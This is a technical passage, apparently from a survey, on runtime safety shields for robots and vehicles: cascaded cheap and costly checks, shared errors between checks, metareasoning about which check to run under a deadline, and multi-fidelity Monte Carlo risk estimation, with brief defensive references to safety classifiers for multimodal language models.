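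A second check can also make the result worse. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues tested cascades that screen requests to models that take images and text as input. The first check was a small classifier that needed little extra computation because it used what the model had already computed for the request. The second, which needed more, ran the model again with a safety prompt. In one test, the first check alone caught 88.9 per cent of unsafe requests and flagged 2.6 per cent of safe ones. Sending the flagged requests to the second check removed the false alarms but cut detection to 29.9 per cent, because the second check alone caught only 35 per cent of unsafe requests.

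Extra computation clearly doesn't guarantee a better verdict, but the size of that drop may not carry over to new data. Some photographs appeared in both the training and test data, which favoured the cheap check. When Zhang, Qiu and colleagues kept the training and test photographs separate, the cheap check's detection rate for another model on the same benchmark fell from 88.0 to 29.9 per cent.

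### A low mean and a fixed deadline

If both verdicts count equally, the order of the checks affects the time taken but not the errors. Running the cheap check first keeps the mean time low. The worst case is still 21 milliseconds, 1 millisecond longer than the costly check takes alone, so a cascade cannot help a costly check meet a deadline it would miss by itself.

If other software reduced the vehicle's time budget to 15 milliseconds, the costly check would never finish in time, and the shield treats a late result as a rejection. A cascade that sends on the actions the cheap check flags would then give the same verdicts as the cheap check alone, with 5 per cent misses and 10 per cent false alarms, while a cascade that sends on the actions it passes would reject every action.

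The mean time also depends on how often the controller proposes unsafe actions. If the share of unsafe proposals rose from 1 to 20 per cent, the first check would flag 27 per cent of all proposals for the second check instead of 11 per cent, and the mean time would double to 6.4 milliseconds. Pokharel and colleagues calculated the same effect for COVID-19 testing in which everyone who tested positive on a rapid test then had a laboratory test. In a population of 100,000, the laboratory would need to run 3,034 tests if 0.05 per cent were infected and 16,400 if 20 per cent were. A mean time measured on quiet roads may therefore be too low for the conditions in which the shield matters most.

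A low mean time is still useful if several machines share a computer, if the battery is small, or if a person waiting for a language model can tolerate an occasional delay. But on a vehicle with a hard deadline, the processor has to be free for the full 21 milliseconds in every control period, even when the shield doesn't need them.

If only actions that pass the cheap check go on to the costlier one, there is time to run both checks on the controller's second choice when the cheap check flags the first. Trying the second choice cuts needless braking from 10.9 to 2.0 per cent of control periods, if both choices are safe and the checks' errors on them are independent. The real improvement is probably smaller, because whatever made the cheap check flag the first choice may make it flag the second too.

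### Errors that both checks share

The figures in the table are based on the assumption that the costly check is equally likely to miss an unsafe action whether the cheap check passed or flagged it. According to *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*, medical researchers often make this assumption because it simplifies the mathematics and because manufacturers typically do not report dependence between tests. The assumption is unlikely to hold when the two checks are simulators that use the same map.

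Suppose that one unsafe proposal in a hundred would take the vehicle into a glass door that is missing from both simulators, and that both checks always miss these proposals. If their overall miss rates stay at 5 and 2 per cent and their other errors are independent, 1.04 per cent of unsafe actions now get past both checks. This is the miss rate of a cascade that sends on the actions the cheap check passes, and it is ten times the figure in the table. If the cascade instead sends on the actions the cheap check flags, its miss rate falls slightly, from 6.9 to 6.0 per cent, because more of the costly check's misses fall on actions that the cheap check has let through. The mean times do not change, since only the cheap check decides what the shield sends on.

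How much worse could it be? *A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test* gives an upper limit on the covariance of two tests, a measure of how far their results go together. Applied to misses, the limit means that the share of unsafe actions that both checks miss,

*m*₁*m* + *c*,

cannot exceed the smaller of *m*₁ and *m*, where *m* is the costly check's overall miss rate and *c* is the covariance. For the vehicle that is 2 per cent. The cheap check would then catch nothing that the costly one missed, so a cascade that sends on passes would miss as much as the costly check alone and raise at least ten times as many false alarms.

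Sending flagged actions on to the costly check also helps less when both checks raise false alarms on the same actions. At worst, the cascade's false-alarm rate rises from 0.1 to 1 per cent, the same as the costly check's alone.

Designers can reduce the overlap between the checks' errors by giving the checks different sensors, or models that different teams built from different data. The functional-safety standard IEC 61508 requires sufficient independence between a learned component and its monitor. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) explains that engineers must look for failures that could affect both, or spread from one to the other, and remove the causes. Two checks in a cascade need the same analysis. In the aircraft-landing tests, the combined monitors improved safety by nearly the sum of their separate gains, which suggests that they caught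 largely different errors.

### Measuring the second check on what reaches it

In the glass-door example, the costly check misses 2 per cent of all unsafe actions, but 21 per cent of those that the cheap check passed and 1 per cent of those that it flagged. A designer who sends passed actions on to the costly check needs the 21 per cent figure. Testing the costly check on a random sample of unsafe actions would estimate the 2 per cent figure instead.

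Real data can show gaps at least as large. In *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) analysed patients who took the same bowel cancer test twice. Among the 1,299 without cancer, the second test was falsely positive in 8.5 per cent overall, but in 49 per cent of those whose first result had been a false positive and 4 per cent of the rest. If doctors had required a second positive result to confirm the first, the combined false-alarm rate would have been nearly 5 per cent, compared with the 0.8 per cent expected if the two tests' errors were independent.

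The missed cancers showed the same pattern, though on much less data. The first test caught nine of the ten cancers and the second caught eight. If their errors were independent, counting a positive result on either test would catch 98 per cent of cancers. It caught only nine of the ten, because the second test also missed the one patient the first had missed. Repeating the same test is an extreme case of shared error, so two different checks should usually do better.

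How well a check works can also depend on which actions reach it. One of the aircraft-landing monitors did well in a first experiment but detected errors less effectively on corrupted images. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* therefore recommends filtering out clearly unfamiliar images first and using that monitor for finer judgements on the rest.

Engineers can measure a cascade by running both checks on the same actions, with known outcomes, and counting the four combinations of verdicts. Ordinary driving provides few of the actions that matter most, because only one in 2,000 of the example vehicle's proposals is both unsafe and passed by the cheap check. Starting with a collection of known unsafe actions is quicker. Of 2,000 such actions, about 100 would pass the cheap check, enough for a rough estimate of how many the costly check then misses.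 The outcomes must come from a source other than the costly simulator, or the simulator will appear to make no errors.

Records from the vehicle in use are a poor basis for estimating how accurate the checks are. If the shield sends only flagged actions to the costly check, that check is never run on the actions that the cheap one passed, and nobody finds out what the rejected actions would have done. Medical statisticians call a similar problem *partial verification*, and Fanshawe and colleagues warn that it biases estimates of accuracy unless the analyst corrects for it. The designer can get some of the missing data by running the costly check later, with no deadline, on a random sample of the actions that the cheap check passed.

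### Sending on the uncertain middle

A cascade lets the cheap check decide only when its score is clear and sends other actions to the costly check, which can avoid some of the first two layouts' errors. In *IDK Cascades* (2017), a fast image classifier can output "I don't know", and only those images go to a slower model. The share of images sent on is the classifier's *IDK rate*.

Suppose the vehicle's cheap check accepts 1 per cent of unsafe actions outright, rejects 1 per cent of safe actions outright, and sends on 19 per cent of each kind. With independent errors, the cascade's miss rate is

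0.01 + 0.19 × 0.02 = 1.4 per cent.

This layout has a false-alarm rate of 1.2 per cent and takes 4.8 milliseconds on average. It looks better than either of the other layouts unless one kind of error matters far more than the other, but it can still take 21 milliseconds in the worst case.

Independence is especially doubtful here, though, because an action that is hard for one check to judge is often hard for the other. If all of the costly check's errors fall in the middle, the cascade misses 3 per cent of unsafe actions and falsely rejects 2 per cent of safe ones. Both rates are higher than the costly check's own, but the cascade takes about a quarter as long on average.

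The layout also depends on the cheap check being uncertain when it is wrong. *Calibrate-Then-Delegate* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples where the cheap check was wrong without being uncertain, from a system that sorts conversations into high-stakes and low-stakes. The cheap check was a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations, and the costly one was a larger language model. An existing rule sent on the conversations in each batch whose scores from the cheap check were closest to the median.

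When set to send on a fifth of the batch, the rule included a low-stakes question about a wrist scan, which the cheap check had judged correctly and the costly one got wrong. It left out a request for ways to damage somebody's car, because the cheap check was confident that the request was low-stakes.

Pona and colleagues instead trained another small model to predict how much the costly check would improve each verdict. When the system could send on up to 35 per cent of conversations, accuracy was 2.8 percentage points higher than with the old rule. They set the threshold for sending a conversation on by using a statistical test on held-out data. The test guarantees with 90 per cent confidence that the expected share sent on stays within its limit, as long as new conversations come from the same distribution. This limits the average load on the costly check but doesn't speed up the verdict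 on any individual conversation.

### TACTIC: a light model and a full one

A robot planner called TACTIC uses two models in a similar way to choose its motions. Madan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *TACTIC*, built it for an arm that pushes and supports things along its whole length, as a carer does when turning a patient in bed. About 12 times a second, the planner generates 100 candidate motions and predicts the result of each over the next eight steps of 25 milliseconds. The full learned model is too slow to do this for all of them in real time, so the program works in stages:

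1. A light model, a small network trained to imitate the full one, scores all 100 candidates.
2. The full model rescores the best ten, and the planner uses these scores to work out the motion.
3. When the next sensor readings arrive, the program compares them with the light model's prediction. If the error is above 0.1, the full model scores every candidate for the next four planning steps.

The first two stages resemble sending on only the actions that pass the first check. If the light model scores a good motion too low, the full model never evaluates it, and the robot may use a worse one. If the light model scores a bad motion too high, the full model can correct the score, unless it makes the same mistake. Shared mistakes are a real possibility because the light model learned from the full one.

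The third stage compares the light model's predictions with sensor readings, so it can reveal an error that the two models share. But the program then relies on the full model, which in that case is wrong too, and the check detects the error only after the robot has moved. The full model also has to score ten times as many candidates in those four steps, so the planner needs the most computation right after a prediction has proved wrong. Madan and colleagues don't report separate timing for these steps or compare their method with a version that always uses the full model.

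TACTIC chooses motions but does not certify them as safe. It adds up penalties for excessive force, joint limits and other faults. Even a motion in which the arm would hit itself only gets a very large penalty, so the planner still produces a motion when every candidate is bad. In tests on a life-size manikin, the robot completed 12 of 20 attempts to roll it onto its side. Forces exceeded the safety limit in an average of 104 time steps per attempt, compared with 141 when a person controlled the arm. Madan and colleagues state that the planner has no formal guarantee and that a deployed robot would also need fallbacks and an emergency stop.

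## Choosing the next check by its expected benefit

A cascade applies the same rule to every proposal, regardless of how much harm an accident would do. A shield could instead estimate how much another check is likely to reduce the expected loss, and run it only if the reduction is worth the time. Computer scientists call this *metareasoning*, or reasoning about which computations to do. Much of the theory comes from game-playing programs, which must choose which lines of play to examine before they move.

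### When a further check has value

A further check has value only if its result could change the decision. Russell (2013), in *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control*, which first appeared in 1990, describes a search method that he developed with Eric Wefald on this principle. The program estimates the net value of each computation it could do next, which is the expected benefit minus a penalty for the computing it uses. It does the computation with the highest net value, repeats this until none has a positive net value, and then plays the move that looks best.

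Suppose the best move so far has an estimated value of *w*, and the program is considering a closer look at another move. Afterwards that move will have some new estimated value *x*, with probability density *p*(*x*). The expected benefit of looking is

∫ *p*(*x*)(*x* − *w*) d*x*, taken over all *x* above *w*.

Values of *x* below *w* add nothing to the expected benefit, because the program would still play the same move. If no possible result exceeds *w*, the benefit is zero, and Russell calls the computation irrelevant. In a preliminary test on the board game Othello, the method won six of eight games against a standard search to a depth of six moves and examined about one-sixtieth as many positions. That comparison leaves out the time the program spent choosing which positions to examine.

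A shield has only two decisions to compare for a single proposal, accepting it and falling back. Let *q* be the current probability that the action is unsafe and *H* the loss from executing an unsafe action. Let every fallback cost 1, whether or not the action was really unsafe. The shield's best expected loss is then the smaller of *qH* and 1. A further check changes *q* to *q*<sub>pass</sub> or *q*<sub>flag</sub>, so its value is

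min(*qH*, 1) − [P(pass) · min(*q*<sub>pass</sub>*H*, 1) + P(flag) · min(*q*<sub>flag</sub>*H*, 1)] − the cost of running it.

### The cascade example with losses

The example vehicle's cheap check misses 5 per cent of unsafe actions and flags 10 per cent of safe ones. Of 10,000 proposed actions, 100 are unsafe. The cheap check passes 5 of these and 8,910 safe ones, so a passed action is unsafe with probability 5/8,915, or 0.056 per cent. It flags 95 unsafe actions and 990 safe ones, so a flagged action is unsafe with probability 95/1,085, or 8.8 per cent.

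Suppose an accident has a loss of 100 and falling back has a loss of 1. Accepting a flagged action has an expected loss of 8.8, so without further information the vehicle falls back. If the costly check runs on all 1,085 flagged actions, it passes 2 per cent of the unsafe ones, or 1.9 on average, and 99 per cent of the safe ones, or about 980. An action that passes is unsafe with probability 0.19 per cent. Accepting it has an expected loss of only 0.19, so the vehicle now accepts it instead of falling back. The total loss is 190 from accidents and 103 from the remaining fallbacks, or 0.27 per flagged action. The expected benefit of the costly check is therefore 1 − 0.27 = 0.73 per flagged action.

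Without the costly check, the vehicle would accept a passed action, with an expected loss of 0.056. The costly check would flag 94 of the 8,915 passed actions, including 4.9 of the 5 unsafe ones. A flagged action is unsafe with probability 5.2 per cent, so the vehicle would use its fallback instead. This would lower the average loss to 0.012, so the check reduces the expected loss by about 0.04 per passed action.

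If an accident counts as a loss of 1,000, the order reverses, and the costly check is worth more on actions the cheap check passed than on those it flagged. A flagged action that then passes the costly check still has an expected loss of 1.9, so the vehicle falls back whatever the costly check finds, and running it has no benefit. On passed actions, the costly check reduces the expected loss from 0.56 to 0.02.

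| Cheap check's verdict | Cost of an accident | Decision without the costly check | Expected loss without it | Expected loss with it | Value of the costly check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 100 | Fall back | 1 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| Passed | 100 | Accept | 0.056 | 0.012 | 0.04 |
| Flagged | 1,000 | Fall back | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Passed | 1,000 | Accept | 0.56 | 0.02 | 0.54 |

These values don't include a penalty for running the check. If that penalty is 0.05, for example because the computation drains the battery, and the penalty for an accident is 100, only flagged actions should go on to the costly check.

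By the same arithmetic, the costly check has some value on flagged actions if the loss from an accident is between about 1.1 and 517, and on passed actions if it is between about 19 and 88,000. A designer should therefore send only flagged actions to the costly check when the loss is below about 19, and only passed actions when it is between about 517 and 88,000. Between 19 and 517, the choice depends on the cost of running the check. Above 88,000, the vehicle should fall back every time, because even two passes leave too much risk.

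### Adding a deadline

Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, treat the whole sequence of checks as one decision problem. Its state is the list of results so far. At each point, the program can pay *c* for another computation or stop and take the action that looks best. If it stops after *N* computations, the value of its policy is

E[−*cN* + the expected utility of the best-looking action],

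and the best policy makes this as large as possible.

The best policy's average number of computations is provably at most the value of perfect information divided by *c*, the penalty for each computation. For a flagged action with an accident penalty of 100, a perfect check would leave only the 8.8 per cent of fallbacks that are needed, so perfect information is worth 0.91. If *c* is 0.1, the best policy does at most about nine computations on average.

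A limit on the average doesn't guarantee meeting a deadline, because a single decision may take much longer. Hay and colleagues give an example in which one option succeeds half the time and another succeeds either one-third or two-thirds of the time. If the penalty for each simulation is small enough, the best policy keeps simulating the uncertain option while its numbers of successes and failures differ by at most one, which can continue without limit.

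The designer can include the elapsed time in the state and allow only computations that can finish in the time left. In a shield, each check must be able to finish within that time even in the worst case, however valuable the check would be.

A deadline also makes the value of one check depend on what else the shield could do with the time. In *Effort Allocation for Deadline-Aware Task and Motion Planning*, Sung, Shperberg and colleagues (2024) study robots that must find a plan and carry it out before a deadline. They argue that the usual value of computation doesn't apply to their problem because it treats each computation separately, while the robot's computations all share the same time.

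This difficulty arises as soon as the vehicle's cheap check flags the controller's first choice, with 24 milliseconds left. Suppose that an accident has a loss of 100, that the second choice would do the task equally well, and that the errors on the two choices are independent. The costly check on the first choice takes 20 milliseconds and has an expected benefit of 0.73. The cheap check on the second choice takes 1 millisecond and has an expected benefit of 0.84, because the second choice will probably pass, and its expected loss would then be only 0.056.

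If the shield starts with the fast check on the second choice, it has 23 milliseconds left, enough to run the slow check on whichever action needs it, and the expected loss is about 0.04. If it starts with the slow check on the first choice, it then has time only for the fast check on the second, and the expected loss is about 0.08.

### Why exact selection is hard

In *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, Conitzer and Sandholm describe a robot that can dig at one of three sites, each of which may hold a different metal. Gold is worth 5 and has a 1 in 8 chance of being at its site. Silver is worth 3 and copper 2, and each has a 1 in 2 chance. Not digging is worth 1. Testing for gold or for copper takes two units of time, testing for silver takes three, and the robot has five units in total.

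The best plan is to test for silver first. If there is silver, the robot should test for gold, because finding copper would not change its choice of action. If there is no silver, it should test for copper. The best second test depends on the first result, so the program has to evaluate a tree of possibilities that grows quickly with the number of actions and tests.

Conitzer and Sandholm prove that even choosing the first test is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time as the problem grows. This holds even if each action has at most one test with two possible results. They show that a fast solution would also solve the knapsack problem of packing the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. The tests correspond to the items, and the time limit corresponds to the weight limit.

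They also show that dividing time among several anytime algorithms is NP-complete, even with exact predictions of how each will improve. The problem becomes easy if every extra unit of time brings less improvement than the one before, but many anytime checks don't behave this way. For example, the reachability check that halves its time step improves only when it completes another round.

A designer can't solve the problem by giving each computation a fixed score, because the benefit of a computation can depend on the other options. Hay and colleagues describe a choice between two uncertain options and a third whose value is known. The first is worth 1.5 or −1.5 with equal probability, and the second 1.75 or 0.25. If the known value is 0, learning the true value of the second option gains nothing, because that option is the best choice at either value, while learning the first gains 0.25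 on average. If the known value is 1, learning the second gains 0.375 on average and learning the first still gains 0.25. Changing only the known value therefore changes which computation is better. In a shield, the fallback corresponds to the known option, so the best order of checks can change with the value of the fallback.

Hardness results describe how quickly a problem gets harder as it grows, so they may not matter for a small shield. With two checks and two candidate actions, there are at most 81 combinations of results, counting "not yet run" as a result. Engineers can work out the best next step for each combination in advance and store it in a table. With ten candidates there are about 3.5 billion combinations, although a short time budget makes most of them impossible.

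### One-step look-ahead

The usual approximation is to value each computation as if it were the last one before the decision. Hay and colleagues prove that this one-step rule never starts computing when the best policy would stop at once. But it often stops too early, because changing a decision may take more than one result.

The one-step rule can miss the value of running two checks together. For flagged actions with an accident cost of 1,000, one pass from the costly check isn't enough to make the vehicle accept, so the rule assigns the check no value and the vehicle falls back. Suppose the vehicle had time for a second check with the same error rates and independent errors. An action that passed both would have an expected loss of only 0.04, so the vehicle could accept it. Across all possible results, the pair of checks would be worth 0.86 per flagged action, but a vehicle following the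 one-step rule would run neither.

Hay and colleagues instead look several computations ahead but consider only one action at a time, comparing it with the best alternative. This would find the value of the pair, but it takes more computation and requires that each computation affect the estimated value of only one action.

### Learning when to compute

Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to select computations*, train a program to estimate how much a computation is worth. The one-step value is usually too low and the value of perfect information is too high, so the program learns a weighted average of the two:

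We can estimate the expected net benefit of a check as *w*₁ · (one-step value) + *w*₂ · (value of perfect information) + *w*₃ · (value of perfect information about the relevant part) − *w*₄ · cost.

The weights *w*₁, *w*₂ and *w*₃ add up to 1. The fourth weight is at least 1, to allow for the resources later computations will use. Training adjusts the weights to maximise the average reward over many simulated decisions.

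In one test, the program could collect up to 29 pieces of evidence, with a penalty for each, before predicting which of two outcomes was more likely. Its average score was always within 5.2 per cent of the best possible policy's. It did 7 to 36 per cent better than the one-step rule whenever the best policy collected more than one piece.

Callaway and colleagues also consider an emergency manager who must decide which cities to evacuate before a tornado arrives. Each simulation gives uncertain evidence about the damage to one city, and there isn't time to run them all. One simulation may not provide enough evidence to justify leaving a city unevacuated, but two or three might. The one-step rule would therefore stop simulating too soon. They report that their learned rule improved the choice of simulations enough to make up for the time it took to run.

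A rule of this kind must still account for the deadline. For a flagged action with an accident cost of 1,000, the one-step value is 0 and perfect information is worth 0.91. Weighting the two equally gives the costly check a value of 0.46 before costs, so the rule might run it. Because the vehicle has time for only one costly check, this would waste 20 milliseconds that it could have spent on the second choice. Running the check would be sensible if there were time for another costly check afterward.

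*AnyStep-WAM* (2026) takes a related approach to choosing how many computing steps a robot's action model should take. A predictor estimates how difficult the situation is and how accurate the result would be with each number of steps. The program picks the smallest number that meets a required accuracy, which rises with the predicted difficulty. If none qualifies, it uses the number with the largest predicted benefit, so the robot still gets an action, whereas a shield would have to fall back.

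### Comparing candidates in a biased simulator

When the controller proposes many actions, the shield can use simulators of different accuracy to narrow them down. Researchers call this problem *multi-fidelity best-arm identification*, where each "arm" is an action. *Multi-Fidelity Best-Arm Identification* (Poiani, Metelli and Restelli, 2022) assumes that each simulator's average score for any action is wrong by at most a known amount, *ξ*.

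Their program first runs the cheapest simulator repeatedly on every candidate. It discards a candidate if some other candidate is better even after the program allows for errors in both, that is, if

(the candidate's average score) + *B* + *ξ* ≤ (the other's average score) − *B* − *ξ*.

The term *B* allows for random variation and shrinks with more runs. When *B* is small enough that more runs would be a poor use of time, the program moves to the next simulator with the remaining candidates. Without *ξ* in the rule, the program might discard the best action just because the faster simulator scores it too low.

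Suppose the score is the clearance from the nearest obstacle and the fast simulator is wrong by up to 3 centimetres. If two actions' true clearances differ by 5 centimetres, the simulator could underestimate the better one by 3 and overestimate the worse one by 3, which would reverse their order. Repeating the simulation wouldn't help. At worst, the simulator can misorder any two actions whose clearances differ by less than 6 centimetres.

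If the true difference is 16 centimetres, the simulator may show only 10. The rule subtracts another 6 to allow for errors in both scores, which leaves 4 centimetres to cover random variation. The number of runs needed grows roughly with the inverse square of this remainder, so the fast simulator might need about 16 times as many runs as an unbiased one with the same random variation. It would still save some time if each run took a twentieth as long. With a true difference of 14 centimetres, only 2 would be left, so the fast simulator might need 49 times as many runs and the unbiased one would finish sooner. If the true difference is 12 centimetres or less, the fast simulator may never rule out the worse action.

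The method has two limitations for a shield. It runs until it has identified the best candidate with a stated probability of being correct, so the deadline may arrive before it finishes. And if all the candidates are unsafe, the one it picks will be unsafe too.

### Switching planners with FaSTrack

FaSTrack bounds how far a machine can be from its plan. The bound depends partly on the top speed of the planner's simple model. *Planning, Fast and Slow* (Fridovich-Keil, Herbert and colleagues, 2017) therefore gives a robot several planners with different top speeds and lets it choose among them while it moves, a method called *meta-planning*.

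A vehicle can follow a slower plan more closely. Suppose the vehicle moves along a straight line without wind and can accelerate or brake at 1 metre per second squared, while the plan can reverse instantly at speed *v*. After a reversal, their velocities differ by 2*v*, and their relative position changes by 2*v*² metres before the vehicle matches the plan's velocity. At best, the vehicle starts *v*² metres on one side of the plan and ends *v*² metres on the other, so the bound on the distance between them is *v*² metres. A planner limited to 1 metre per second has a bound of 1 metre. Halving its speed limit reduces the bound to 25 centimetres, so it can use much narrower gaps.

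The meta-planner builds a tree of possible routes from randomly chosen points. For each link, it enlarges the obstacles by the fast planner's bound and looks for a clear path. If it finds none, it tries the slow planner, which has a smaller bound. After finding a complete route, it keeps searching until its time limit and saves the quickest route found.

Changing from the slow planner to the fast one is always safe, because the fast planner's larger bound contains the slow planner's smaller one. Before changing from fast to slow, the machine must get inside the smaller bound, and to do so it may first have to leave the larger one. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues give the example of a car that is circling a point as tightly as it can and must swing outwards before it can drive towards the centre.

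They therefore compute in advance every position the machine might pass through during the switch, using a pursuit game like the one that gives the error bound. This produces a *switching safety bound* and a controller for the switch. As long as the planner keeps obstacles outside these bounds, the machine can switch safely, however badly the planner behaves. They prove this and demonstrate the method on a small quadrotor.

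"Fast" and "slow" refer to the robot's speed here, and the slow planner doesn't necessarily take more computing time. Computing time still affects the guarantee, because the sensors' range must be at least the error bound plus the distance the plan could move while the program computes a new one. With a bound of 1 metre, a speed of 1 metre per second and half a second of planning, the sensors need a range of 1.5 metres. The guarantee covers only stationary obstacles.

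### Choosing a simulator when no action is waiting

Before deployment, engineers can choose between simulators that need little computation and ones that need more, without having to meet a control deadline. *Optimizing Falsification for Learning-Based Control Systems* (Shahrooei, Kochenderfer and Baheri, 2024) describes a program that searches for conditions in which a trained controller breaks a safety rule. The program uses a statistical model to predict how close each scenario comes to a violation. It picks the scenario and simulator that it expects to give the most information about the worst scenario per unit of computation, runs the simulation and updates the model.

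*Multi-Fidelity Hybrid Reinforcement Learning via Information Gain Maximization* (Sifaou and Simeone, 2025) uses a similar rule to train a controller within a total cost budget. If no simulator provides enough information for its cost, the method uses the most accurate one. Sifaou and Simeone tested it on a simulated running robot, with cheaper simulators that had up to 2.75 times the correct gravity. At every budget they tried, the method produced a better controller than using one simulator throughout. Dividing the budget equally among the simulators did nearly as well when the budget was large, but much worse when it was small.

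In these uses, a simulation that takes longer than expected only adds to the total running time, so average running times are good enough. Gaining information is also a reasonable aim, since engineers don't yet know what decisions it will support. A shield makes one particular decision, and the most informative check may be useless for it. In the example vehicle, the costly check gives about 0.37 bits of information about whether a flagged action is unsafe, and 0.004 bits for a passed one. A rule based on information would strongly favour checking the flagged action. But with an accident cost of 1,000, the check is worth nothing on the flagged action and 0.54 on the passed one.

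### Losses, probabilities and the time to choose

Minimising the expected loss doesn't limit the number of unsafe actions. If the loss is 100 for an accident and 0.05 for running the costly check, the rule accepts every action that passes the cheap check and runs the costly check only on flagged ones. The vehicle would then carry out about 50 unsafe actions an hour, 36 of them after the cheap check alone, and this would still minimise the expected loss. The designer also has to choose the loss for an accident, and the best decisions at 100 and at 1,000 are almost opposite.

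The probabilities may also be wrong. Suppose the vehicle enters a busy street and the share of unsafe proposals rises from 1 to 20 per cent, but the rule still uses the old figure. With an accident cost of 100, the estimated benefit of the costly check on a passed action is 0.04. This is less than the running cost of 0.05, so the rule accepts the action without running the check. The true expected loss from accepting is 1.37, and the costly check would have reduced it to 0.05.

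Similar problems arise outside robotics. *VOILA* (2026) describes a program that chooses the image quality needed to answer a question about a picture, and shows that its choices are close to the best possible if its probability estimates are calibrated. *Retaining Repair Hypotheses for Cost-Aware Execution* (2026) compared ways of choosing up to four diagnostic tests for each of 24 devices. With starting beliefs weighted by AI, choosing tests by their expected effect on the workload gave a total cost of 8,069, compared with 8,216 for choosing by information gain. With equal starting weights, information gain gave the lower total, 7,921 compared with 7,978. The differences are small, but they show that the better selection rule can depend on the starting beliefs.

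Choosing the next check also takes time. Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, ask how to divide limited time between metareasoning and the task itself. Lin (2015), in *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty*, explains that one can't simply solve this exactly, because deciding how long to spend on choosing is itself a metareasoning problem, and so is deciding how long to spend on that, without end. According to *Metareasoning in uncertain environments* (2024), work in the field usually describes the best selection but neglects how a machine would compute it.

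*Minimum-Sufficient Knowledge and Computation for Wind Energy Predictive Analysis* (2026) adds that choosing between less and more demanding predictions is worthwhile only if it saves more resources than it uses. In the example vehicle, two fast checks and one slow check take 22 of the 25 milliseconds available, so all the choosing must fit in the other 3, even in the worst case. Looking up the choice in a precomputed table would easily fit, but searching through possible sequences of checks each time might not.

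### Letting only a sound check accept

A designer can address much of this criticism by limiting what the selection rule may do. The rule chooses which check to run next and on which action, but the shield accepts an action only after the action passes a sound check. If the deadline arrives first, the shield uses its fallback action. A wrong probability can then waste time and cause needless fallbacks, but it cannot make the shield accept an unsafe action if the sound check's assumptions hold.

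When only a sound check can accept an action, the shield doesn't have to weigh the harm an accident would cause. It only has to find an action that the sound check is likely to pass in time. Suppose a vehicle's sound check takes up to 20 milliseconds and passes 99 per cent of safe actions. A fast check has flagged the vehicle's first choice of action and passed its second, and the remaining 23 milliseconds are enough for one run of the sound check. The probability that the vehicle will have to fall back is about 10 per cent if it runs the sound check on the first choice, and about 1 per cent if it runs it on the second. The fast check's results therefore help the vehicle avoid a fallback, even though they aren't enough to accept an action.

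Meta-planning divides the work in the same way. The error bounds hold even if its random search selects a poor route. Zhong and colleagues' learned ranking has a similarly limited role, since separate fixed rules determine which actions the robot may take.

*Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026) combines ideas from shields and metareasoning in a supervisor for AI agents that operate graphical interfaces. The supervisor separates proposing an action from permitting it and uses metareasoning to justify acting once there is enough evidence. It decides what to permit by testing the evidence collected so far, so unlike a sound check, it doesn't guarantee a correct result. The supervisor also limits attempts to recover from errors. Removing that limit raised the success rate slightly but made the agent much slower.

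The division works only if a sound check exists and can finish in time. Otherwise, no order of checks would let the shield accept an action.

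## Combining fast and slow simulations into one risk estimate

If no sound check can finish in time, a shield can still estimate the probability that a proposed action will lead to an accident, and accept the action only if the estimate is low enough. It estimates this probability by simulating the action many times with random disturbances. A slow, accurate simulator can complete only a few runs before the deadline, while a fast, less accurate one can complete many. Running both on some of the same inputs can often give a better estimate than the slow simulator alone would give in the same time, though the gain may disappear for rare accidents.

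### Estimating risk by repeated simulation

A *Monte Carlo* simulation draws random values for uncertain quantities, such as friction or wind, simulates what follows the action, and records whether the machine crashes. It repeats this many times and estimates the crash probability *p* as the share of runs that end in a crash.

*Real-Time GPU-Accelerated Monte Carlo Evaluation of Safety-Critical AEB Systems Under Uncertainty* (Karjol and Alawneh, 2026) repeatedly simulates a car braking for a stationary vehicle from about 108 kilometres per hour, varying the car's speed, mass and air resistance and the road's friction and slope. On average, the car needed 79.2 metres to stop. If it started braking at that distance from the vehicle, it would crash in about 47 per cent of runs. To reduce this to 1 per cent, it would have to start at 111.1 metres. The difference between these two distances cannot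 be estimated from a single simulation with average values.

After *N* runs, the standard deviation of the estimate is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*).

When the crash probability *p* is small, the standard deviation of an estimate from *N* runs is about 1/√(*Np*) times *p*. The number of runs must therefore be much larger than 1/*p*, as *Monte Carlo Motion Planning for Robot Trajectory Optimization Under Uncertainty* (Janson, Schmerling and Pavone, 2015) points out. If *p* is 1 per cent, 100 runs contain one crash on average, and the standard deviation is about as large as *p*. Reducing it to a tenth of *p* takes 10,000 runs.

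### Correcting a few slow runs with many fast ones

Suppose the example vehicle has 25 milliseconds, a slow simulator that takes 5 milliseconds per run, and a fast one that takes 0.05. It has time for five slow runs or 500 fast ones. A risk estimate from only five runs can vary a lot by chance. Using 500 fast runs greatly reduces that variation, but according to *Analytically Optimal Sample Allocations for Nested Multivariate Multifidelity Control Variate Estimators* (2026), replacing the slow model with a fast one introduces bias.

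A *multi-fidelity estimator* uses both simulators:

1. Draw *n* random inputs and run both simulators on each.
2. Draw more inputs, up to a total of *N*, and run only the fast simulator on them.
3. Use the fast simulator's results to see whether the first *n* inputs were unusually easy or hard, and correct the slow simulator's average accordingly.

For example, suppose each run gives the vehicle's clearance from a wall. On four shared inputs, the average clearance is 12 centimetres in the slow simulator and 16 in the fast one. The fast simulator's average over all 100 inputs is 14, so by its measure the four shared inputs were 2 centimetres easier than usual. With a weight of 0.9, the program subtracts 1.8 centimetres from the slow average and reports 10.2.

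In general,

estimate = *ȳ*<sub>n</sub> + *a*(*x̄*<sub>N</sub> − *x̄*<sub>n</sub>),

where *ȳ*<sub>n</sub> is the slow simulator's average over the shared inputs, *x̄*<sub>n</sub> is the fast simulator's average over the same inputs, *x̄*<sub>N</sub> is its average over all *N* inputs, and *a* is the weight. The fast simulator's own bias cancels out, because *x̄*<sub>N</sub> and *x̄*<sub>n</sub> both contain it. If the fast simulator overestimated every clearance by a metre, the estimate would be the same.

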